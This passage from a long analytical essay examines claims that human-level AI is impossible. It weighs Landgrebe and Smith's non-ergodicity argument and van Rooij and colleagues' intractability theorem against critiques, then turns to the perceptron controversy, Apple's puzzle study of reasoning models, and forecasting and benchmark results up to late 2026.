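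In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Smith supports the claim that the knowledge will never arrive by saying that it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that such a revolution was possible. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus, which their hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined. The history of matrix multiplication suggests that expert pessimism about future mathematics deserves only a little weight. Landgrebe and Smith also base their forecast on what the human mind can create, with or without the help of optimisation algorithms, but AI systems have begun to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

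A proof that nobody could *find* the right program with feasible resources would support the claim much more strongly. Complexity theorists have attempted such a proof, but Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not include one.

### Whether a machine must copy the brain

The book says that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. If this is false, the difficulty of modelling brains might not matter. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces a system's inner workings in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. AI researchers mostly want the outputs. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." People also built steam engines, which the book itself gives as an example of systems that nobody can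 fully analyse.

Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montréal, argues that predicting to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land may be impossible, but building a model that behaves as hurricanes in general do is much easier. Similarly, a machine with human-level intelligence would not have to copy any particular person. The book also argues that even a good approximation of a complex system will diverge from the real one exponentially fast. That may be true of a simulated person, whose thoughts would soon differ from the original's. But this difference would not by itself make the simulation less intelligent, just as a phone call at breakfast could change a person's thoughts that afternoon without making the person less intelligent.

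Simon doubts that a machine would even have to be complex in the book's technical sense, because the aim is human-level intelligence, not human-level complexity. He also thinks that artificial neural networks may have many of the seven features. Their parameters change during training. Training can get stuck in one of many end states depending on where it started, which makes it non-ergodic, and it can be close to chaotic. Brains and learning machines would then both be non-ergodic.

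The 2026 paper cites neither review, but in it Landgrebe and Smith argue that a partial model of the brain would not be enough. They say that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to function, and that neurological illness and intoxication show how much harm even a partial fault can do. This is good evidence about brains but weak evidence about other designs, since an electric motor runs without spark plugs even though a petrol engine stops without them.

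### Learning in a changing world

People also learn from limited data in a changing world, without guarantees. If non-ergodicity prevents every learner whose past differs from its future from succeeding, it should prevent people too. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people succeed, so they need to identify a difference between people and machines that explains that success.

Simon questions whether individuals really cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. The best tools anyone has for coping with a hurricane are computer models, which are approximations. If such models are good enough to count as coping, a machine can cope by using them. If they aren't, people don't cope either, and human-level intelligence cannot require it. Rapaport gives the example of self-driving cars, for which the book demands the reliability of a mathematical proof, though human drivers don't meet that standard.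 He adds that every thinker has to ignore most of what is going on in order to act at all, so a partial model may be a requirement of intelligence rather than a defect.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, a reply to the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, say that a machine can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison doesn't help them much, because a forecast that is wrong in many details still predicts the weather better than a person can by looking out of the window. In 2026 they say that the brain simply can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes, which restates what needs explaining. As materialists they must think that some physical mechanism lets the brain do this, and they have not shown that a computer could not use a mechanism with the same results.

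Landgrebe and Smith's original test was conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that for mathematical reasons nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality". Their 2022 book added that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT was released within months. Rapaport, who thinks that ChatGPT understands nothing, wrote in 2023 that it arguably does respond this way. One can still defend the 2019 claim by pointing to the phrase "full generality", because any machine will get some conversations wrong. But people also misread puns and cries for help, so they would fail that standard too.

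### Contaminated tests and questions about the future

Scores on standard AI tests have risen steeply, but Landgrebe and Smith answer that many of the tests are compromised. Language models train on much of the public internet, which may include the test questions and answers. A score contaminated in this way measures memory and is weak evidence of how the model handles new problems.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored near 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which would make models look worse than they are. But the audit also found that models from several companies could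 reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses some code that was never public, leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release in 2025, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of this gap arises because the newer tasks are longer and harder. They also accept that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is missing, and that models still show measurable but more modest performance on tests that resist contamination.

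They then predict that machines will fail on data that developers hold back from training and continually renew, because machines cannot handle sequences of text that their training material did not contain. Taken literally, this was already false when they wrote it. Most long sentences that people type into a chatbot are new to it, and it usually handles them. The more interesting reading is that machines will fail when the world has changed since their training.

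Forecasting tests that directly. The result of a future election cannot have leaked into a model's training data, so contamination cannot explain a good forecast. Elections, wars and markets are also clear examples of what the book calls complex systems. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it has about fifty questions, such as whether the United States will attack Iran. In the spring of 2026 people took the top two places and an AI came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that in September an AI won for the first time.

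Luck can strongly affect a result based on fifty questions, so a larger comparison is more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, where zero would mean a tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5 per cent of the time. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. The result doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the margin of error is roughly six points either way and four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

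In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter, but the tournament results also suggest that they are close.

These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction and against the inference from "the distribution changes" to "no adequate model can be had". If an adequate model is one that does the task about as well as skilled people, developers have obtained one for questions of this kind. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the questions are short-term and clearly worded, and that enough of the past carries over for statistics to work. That may well be true, but it would also mean that a complex, non-ergodic world can be regular enough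 for a machine to learn from. They would then have to show, one ability at a time, where the world is too irregular for a machine to learn from.

A tie in forecasting is still far from general intelligence. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the top systems are usually specialised ones built by forecasting companies, with general-purpose models about six months behind. He also lists other kinds of question on which nobody yet knows how well AI does, including conditional questions such as how an election result would change the chances of a stock market crash. Forecasting also does not test the practical intelligence that Landgrebe and Smith emphasise in the new edition of their book, the unconscious skill that guides most of what people do. They say that no training data for it could ever exist, but a robot that records its own attempts to fold a shirt is producing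 data of at least a related kind. Engineers can find out by trying whether such data will be enough.

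## The claim that learning human-like AI from data is intractable

A program with human-level intelligence might exist but take more computation to find than anyone will ever have. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove this about machine learning. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her five co-authors assume that human thought is a form of computation, so that some program behaves as people do. They claim that finding this program is intractable, not that it is undecidable, and their argument doesn't use non-ergodicity.

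Van Rooij and colleagues think that many AI researchers have slid from the claim that scientists can in principle explain thinking as computation to the claim that engineers can in practice build a machine that thinks. As early as 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described it as a working hypothesis of the field that programmers could make digital computers carry out any process of thought that psychologists had explained. Van Rooij and colleagues reply with a line from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, "possible in principle bakes no bread". They coin the word "makeism" for the view that building a mind is enough to explain it, or even the only way to explain it, and object that this view assumes someone can build one.

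"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" is right to reject the inference that building a mind is feasible in practice because it is possible in principle. But the failure of that argument doesn't show that building a mind is infeasible. The paper's case for infeasibility depends on its theorem.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem concerns Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. The engineer can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, and both are strings of bits. The examples contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail, unlike the text real companies collect from the internet. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

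Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. Given samples from D and a limit K on the length of the program, Dr. Ingenia must find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description in bits. The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like in such a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The search for A may also fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success, δ(n), shrinks no faster than that.

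The standard for success is very low. If two of ten possible behaviours are human-like in any given situation, random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and both ε(n) and δ(n) are 1/n², the engineer, Dr. Ingenia, needs an algorithm that succeeds 20.01 per cent of the time, and needs to find one only once in 10,000 attempts. According to van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia theorem, even this is intractable.

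### How one hard problem makes another hard

The proof is a reduction, like the earlier proof that no program can detect all harm. A reduction turns any fast method for problem Y into a fast method for problem X, so if X is hard, Y must be hard too.

For example, let X be the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, and let Y be the problem of deciding whether a list splits into two groups with equal totals. Suppose the list is 4, 5, 8, 9, which adds up to 26, and the target is 14. Adding a 2 to the list raises the total to 28, so two equal groups must each add up to 14. The group without the added 2 then contains only original numbers, and they add up to the target. In this case, 5 and 9 form that group, and 4, 8 and 2 form the other. A similar trick works for every list and target, so a fast method for Y would also provide a fast method for X.

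Computer scientists have good reason to think that X is hard, and therefore that Y is too. But a proof of this kind establishes only worst-case hardness, which means that no fast method works for *every* list. Many lists are easy. If the total is odd, no equal split exists, and a list of a million sevens can be split into two equal halves. Showing that a particular list is hard to split would require an argument about that list.

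Van Rooij and colleagues start their reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a fast program of at most a given length predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true.

Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and proceed as follows:

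1. Run the method on the examples to get an algorithm.
2. Test the algorithm on fresh examples and record its score.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best algorithm.
4. If it clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

This would very probably give the right answer, and quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Dr. Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

### Where the hardness comes from

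The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which settled a question open for three decades. Each of Hirahara's examples hides a random bit, which is also its label. He splits the bit into shares, so that only certain groups of shares are enough to recover it, and encrypts each share with its own random key. A program that contains the keys to a sufficient group recovers the bit every time, while a program with too few keys can barely do better than guess. Since keys take up space, the shortest successful program contains the keys to the smallest sufficient group. Computer scientists already knew that finding the size of that group is hard.

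The precise term is NP-hard. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a suitable proof of a "yes" answer that fast. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no such method exists, but the question was still open in late November 2026. Because the reductions use random choices, the theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption, also unproved, that even randomised methods with a small chance of error cannot solve every problem in NP quickly.

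The assumption is reasonable. A bigger weakness is that, as Hirahara remarks, it is easy to find *some* program that fits his examples, using Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations. Deciding whether a short program would also work is hard, and in his construction "short" means shorter than a single input. Dr. Ingenia could fit these data easily if allowed a program slightly longer than the description of one situation. Real developers have room for far longer programs. A million words of text take up about 5 × 10^7 bits, while a trillion-parameter model holds roughly 10^13.

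Defenders of the theorem could use a different proof. As Hirahara notes, researchers since the 1980s have been able to show, assuming that certain codes are secure, that there are data on which every efficient learner fails, however long its programs. This proof would not depend on K, but the hard data would still be encrypted messages or something like them.

### Whether the data are human

Michael Guerzhoy's central point in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) is that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. The reduction feeds the learning method data from Perfect-vs-Chance. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail completely on Hirahara's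 encrypted bits, and the proof would not apply to it.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they look at contain objects with edges and surfaces. If D means human behaviour, nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to learning it. If D means any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, the proof works, but it shows only that some data are too hard for any efficient learner. Guerzhoy says this has been well known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

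Guerzhoy also tests the argument on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. If photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours, every step of the proof stays the same, so learning to label ImageNet should be intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that labelling photographs is a narrow task, and that they allow for success on small problems. Guerzhoy's other example, sorting pictures into dark and bright by their average brightness, is harder to answer because the task is easy at any size, and the same argument would make learning it intractable too.

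It is a mistake to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. Guerzhoy illustrates this with satisfiability, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of a set of variables so that every clause on a list holds. A clause might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The general problem is NP-hard, but there is a fast method when each clause involves only two variables. "A is true or B is false" means that if A is false, B must be false too, so a computer can follow these forced choices and check whether any lead to a contradiction. The NP-hardness of satisfiability in general therefore doesn't show that a particular list of clauses is intractable.

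Learning theorists often deliberately ask for worst-case guarantees. Hirahara and Nanashima's *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* describes the standard requirement that a learner succeed on every function in a class and on every distribution of examples. This requirement is sensible for someone who wants a guarantee, but Dr. Ingenia only has to learn about people.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task is at least as hard as the one in their theorem, because they gave the engineer so many advantages. Guerzhoy's objection undermines this argument too. Clean data make the theorem's task easier, but allowing the data to follow any distribution may make it much harder, and nobody has shown that it is easier than the real task overall.

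### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. He leaves open whether someone could repair the proof, and describes three obstacles.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and nobody has one. Van Rooij has responded on this point in a post on X, which Guerzhoy cites as implying that it matters that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. This restriction is real, and it is natural because brains produce behaviour quickly. But it still includes far too many distributions, such as those produced by a program that outputs meaningless strings of symbols or one that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Guerzhoy says that a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary would be highly interesting, but that the paper doesn't contain one.

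Another possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow instructions for encrypting a message, among other things, so perhaps the data include examples as hard as Hirahara's. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down, while the task may become unnatural if the data omit it. Neither a learner nor a human observer could predict the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key used only once. People may also mostly follow algorithms already published as computer code, which a machine could learn from directly.

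Some unpredictable behaviour wouldn't matter, because AI-by-Learning requires only a behaviour that people might show. Nobody can predict the password that a stranger will choose, for example, but any plausible password would do. Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* argues more generally that learning systems cope with complex data by modelling them with probabilities that a computer can calculate.

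The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learning method favour some patterns over others. By the no-free-lunch theorems, no bias helps when averaged over all possible problems, but a bias can help greatly with the patterns that actually occur. For example, convolutional neural networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, apply the same small filters to every part of a picture, so a network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can detect it in another. This works well for photographs but would be of little use for images with shuffled pixels.

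The existing proof can ignore inductive bias because D can be anything, so for every bias there is some data it doesn't suit. Once D is fixed as human behaviour, a proof would have to show that no efficient method has a bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody knows of a bias good enough for human-level AI, and that perhaps nobody ever will, but he knows of no proof that finding one is mathematically impossible.

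### Apparent success

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI already works. They reply that engineers built every existing system with a fast procedure, or with a slow one that they cut short, and that neither can have solved an intractable problem. They conclude that any such system must be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in a vast number of other situations. They extend this argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning, which they consider as open-ended as the whole mind. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help. If engineers could efficiently make and join the pieces, they could efficiently make the whole, which the theorem rules out.

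All of this depends on the theorem being about human behaviour. If it isn't, calling a system a "decoy" is an empirical claim that has to be tested for each system. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which closer testing revealed differences between AI systems and people, and those studies remain valuable whether or not the theorem applies. But they also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, which makes it hard to see what result could count against their view.

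They even say that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard. This is implausible for ordinary conversation. If ten words out of a vocabulary of 20,000 make sense at each point, a random string of twenty words is a sensible reply about once in 10^66 attempts, and language models produce sensible replies far more often. Strictly speaking, no test of a finished system could settle the matter, because the standard only has to be met "for sufficiently large n", and the theorem doesn't specify how large.

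### Whether the Sun will die first

In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest, who co-wrote the original paper, restated the argument in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They write that the theorem implies that making human-level AI by machine learning takes astronomical resources: "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and won't even get close.

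These statements are much stronger than the theorem, even if one ignores Guerzhoy's objection, which the article doesn't discuss. The Sun has about five billion years left. At the 2025 efficiency of 10^13 operations per joule, a one-gigawatt data centre could perform roughly 10^39 operations in that time. The sentence about the Sun is justified only if learning human behaviour takes more operations than that, and the theorem doesn't give a number. It describes how the work grows as situations get longer without limit, and a quantity can grow exponentially and still be small at the sizes that matter. For example, 1.0001^n is only about 22,000 when n is 100,000, though it passes 10^43 by the time n reaches a million. Nobody knows what the growth rate would be for human behaviour, or how many bits it takes to describe the situations that people face.

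The article is more careful in places. A footnote in its preprint accepts that AI systems may predict or imitate human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and denies only that they can do so across all domains. The preprint also says that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably, but the journal version changes this to "cannot realistically". The softer wording suits an empirical forecast, which people can reasonably make, but the sentence about the Sun presents the forecast as a consequence of a theorem.

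### Learning from something other than people

If someone repaired the proof, it would show that no efficient method could learn human-like behaviour from samples of it. A human-like program would still be logically possible, since the theorem assumes that one exists. The laws of nature would also permit a computer to run it, because van Rooij and colleagues allow the program itself to be fast. Physical law would rule out only finding the program by learning from samples, since for long enough situations the search would need more operations than the universe can supply.

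Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr. Ingenia may use any method, which makes the theorem sound more general than it is. Dr. Ingenia may process the samples in any way, but has no other information about the target. A team that also used brain scans, a theory of psychology or the rules of chess would be solving a different problem from the one in the theorem.

Evolution produced human intelligence without samples of human behaviour to copy. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human language, then either P equals NP or our existence was an exponentially unlikely accident. He would sooner doubt that P and NP differ. His argument has a flaw like the one he found in the theorem, because evolution solved a single case of one size, while intractability concerns how difficulty grows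 across all cases. Evolution does count against the idea that every method must take astronomically long, since it took about four billion years on one planet, less time than the Sun has left. Even that evidence is weak, because beings who can ask the question will always find that evolution succeeded where they live, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere.

Engineers have a faster alternative in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For example, a system tries to prove a mathematical statement, a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to accepted proofs. The intractability theorem would still apply if the reward were for matching recorded human behaviour, but here the reward is for being correct, and no human needs to have proved the statement before. Developers usually start from a model trained on human writing,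 but that model doesn't have to be human-like in every situation. It only has to succeed often enough to give the training something to strengthen.

The aim of AI-by-Learning is also different. A behaviour counts as a success only if a person might have shown it, so a superintelligent agent would fail whenever it did something no human could, such as producing a proof beyond any human mathematician. Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly concerned with human thought, and could fairly say that such a machine would teach psychologists little about it, but the machine might still be extremely capable.

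Checkable tasks also have worst-case limits. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard, so if the usual assumptions are true, no system can do it quickly for every statement. AI systems have still proved long-open theorems, because those particular theorems had proofs that the systems could find. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI and other advances in computing have already delivered most of the benefits that would follow if P equalled NP.

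Many kinds of work have no automatic checker. For example, no program can certify that a treaty is wise or a condolence letter is kind. Developers often train systems for such work on people's ratings instead. Ratings are samples of human behaviour, so a repaired theorem might apply here, but it would have to show that human ratings in particular are too hard to learn.

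## What failed attempts show: perceptrons and language models

Van Rooij and colleagues meant their theorem to cover every way of learning from human behaviour. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on one simple kind of learning machine in their book *Perceptrons*. Over the next few years most AI researchers lost interest in a much wider family of machines, which later came to include today's language models.

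The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it is a single unit that multiplies each of several inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake. By 1960 Rosenblatt's group had shown that if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, training will find such a set in a finite number of rounds. Rosenblatt and the New York Times suggested that such machines would soon see, win at chess and reproduce.

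### One layer and two

For some tasks no weights do the job. The simplest is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit then has to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

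Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. That contradicts the last condition, so no single unit can compute exclusive-or, however long anyone trains it.

Three units in two layers can compute XOR. Both units in the first layer add the two inputs. One has a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 if either input is 1. The other has a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only if both are. The final unit subtracts the second output from the first and has a threshold of 0.5. If exactly one input is 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1, which is above the threshold, so the final unit outputs 1. If both inputs are 1, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, and if both are 0, it is 0 − 0 = 0. These are below the threshold, so the final unit outputs 0.

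Minsky and Papert's theorems are more general. Their perceptrons take an image of n points as input. Each detector in a layer receives input from some of the points, and a final unit weighs the detectors' outputs. One task they studied is parity, the task of telling whether the number of active points is odd. Exclusive-or is parity for two points.

Suppose each detector receives input from at most k points. Parity doesn't depend on *which* points are active, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the points still gives the right answers. The total that the final unit compares with its threshold is then a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of active points. As m goes from 0 to n, the number of points in the image, the right answer changes n times, so the total must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree at most k can cross the threshold at most k times.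 Therefore k must be at least n, and at least one detector must receive input from all n points.

They also proved that, to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, detectors need inputs from more points as the image grows. Both results ended the hope that a machine could recognise such patterns by combining many small, local observations in one step.

Neither result applies to networks with more layers. Chaining 999 copies of the small exclusive-or network above would compute the parity of 1,000 points, with no unit having more than two inputs. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of such units can compute any logical function, and *Perceptrons* mentions this. But they lacked a good way to train the inner layers. Rosenblatt's rule corrects a unit by comparing its output with the right one, but training examples give the right output only for the final unit.

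### From a theorem to a verdict

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert judged intuitively, without a proof, that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. In a 1971 report aimed at funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about what networks with an inner layer could compute, but that they believed such networks could do little more than simple perceptrons.

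Reviewers disagreed about how much the book had settled. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, called it "a great book" in *Science*. H. D. Block (not the philosopher of the lookup table) objected that it covered a "severely limited class of machines" and that its title was misleading.

Work on neural networks shrank in the 1970s, and historians disagree about how far Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* was responsible. Some say it helped discourage the main American funding agencies. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the "official" reading of the debate, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI. This rival school programmed computers with explicit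 rules and had its own institutions and funds to justify. Minsky and Papert themselves said in 1988 that work had stalled because nobody had found a better training rule than Rosenblatt's. A reader's comment under the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* adds that the necessary chips would probably have been unaffordable.

These explanations are compatible, and two of them identify something that researchers did not yet have. If technological possibility requires both material and conceptual means, as Record says, researchers in 1970 may have lacked both for building useful deep networks. Olazaran goes further, arguing that technical superiority never closes a scientific controversy, because what counts as superior is settled only by closing it. That is hard to reconcile with the perceptron controversy, which reopened in large part because of a better training method.

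The method was backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986, though others had discovered versions of it earlier. It replaces each unit's sudden threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small, calculable change in the error. A computer works back from the output through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or and parity. Rumelhart's group concluded that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced".

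Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems are still true, but they concern a kind of perceptron that nobody now needs to use. Apart from the theorems, Minsky and Papert doubted deeper networks because people had tried and failed to train them.

### Puzzles that reasoning models failed

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported a failure that many people took as a verdict on language models. They tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The tests were four puzzles that can be made any size, and a simulator checked every move. The researchers avoided the usual mathematics tests because the models might have seen the answers during training, and because such tests cannot be made harder in regular steps.

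One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must transfer the stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This means moving all the smaller disks off the largest one before moving it, then moving them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves needed and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

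Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, or more, its accuracy was close to zero. The accuracy of all five reasoning models tested collapsed at some size on each puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers included the solution method in the instructions, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

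Solution length alone did not explain the pattern. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. They concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles represent only a small part of reasoning.

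*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared the same month. Its human author credits Claude Opus, another AI model, with most of the writing. It objects that the study confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out long answers. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move, which is too few to list them. A short program could print them all, so the comment recommends accepting other forms of answer. It also points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat.

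These objections are correct about the largest puzzles but don't explain why the models failed smaller ones. With eight disks, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 250 for each move, and River Crossing with three pairs has a solution. Small slips are a better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will complete 31 moves about 73 per cent of the time, 255 moves about 8 per cent, and 1,023 moves about once in 30,000 attempts. Slips would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, since it is famous and they probably knew it already. They don't explain why Claude's first error came earlier with 12 disks than with ten. The study showed that these models could not reliably carry out long procedures by writing down every step. That matters to anyone who used them in 2025, though most people couldn't write out 1,023 moves without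 a slip either.

### Scores that rose within months

Later models have done well on other puzzles, which the organisation ARC Prize designs to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each task in its ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task, so all the tasks are solvable, unlike some of the river crossings. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about five minutes per ARC-AGI-2 task. The successor test, also called ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, in which players must discover the controls and the goal.

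A separate test, the Remote Labor Index, uses real paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) on behalf of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects range from architecture to video animation, and human evaluators count one as a success only if the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

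| Test | Earlier best or leading score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | none at launch | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

All the ARC figures come from ARC Prize. The 3 per cent is from the paper that introduced the test, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), and the starting score on ARC-AGI-3 is from that test's own launch paper. The 95.8 and 100 per cent are in ARC Prize's table of results, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its figure of 70.3 per cent in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mazeika and colleagues published the 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*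 later put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, then published the 41.3 per cent, for a newer model, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

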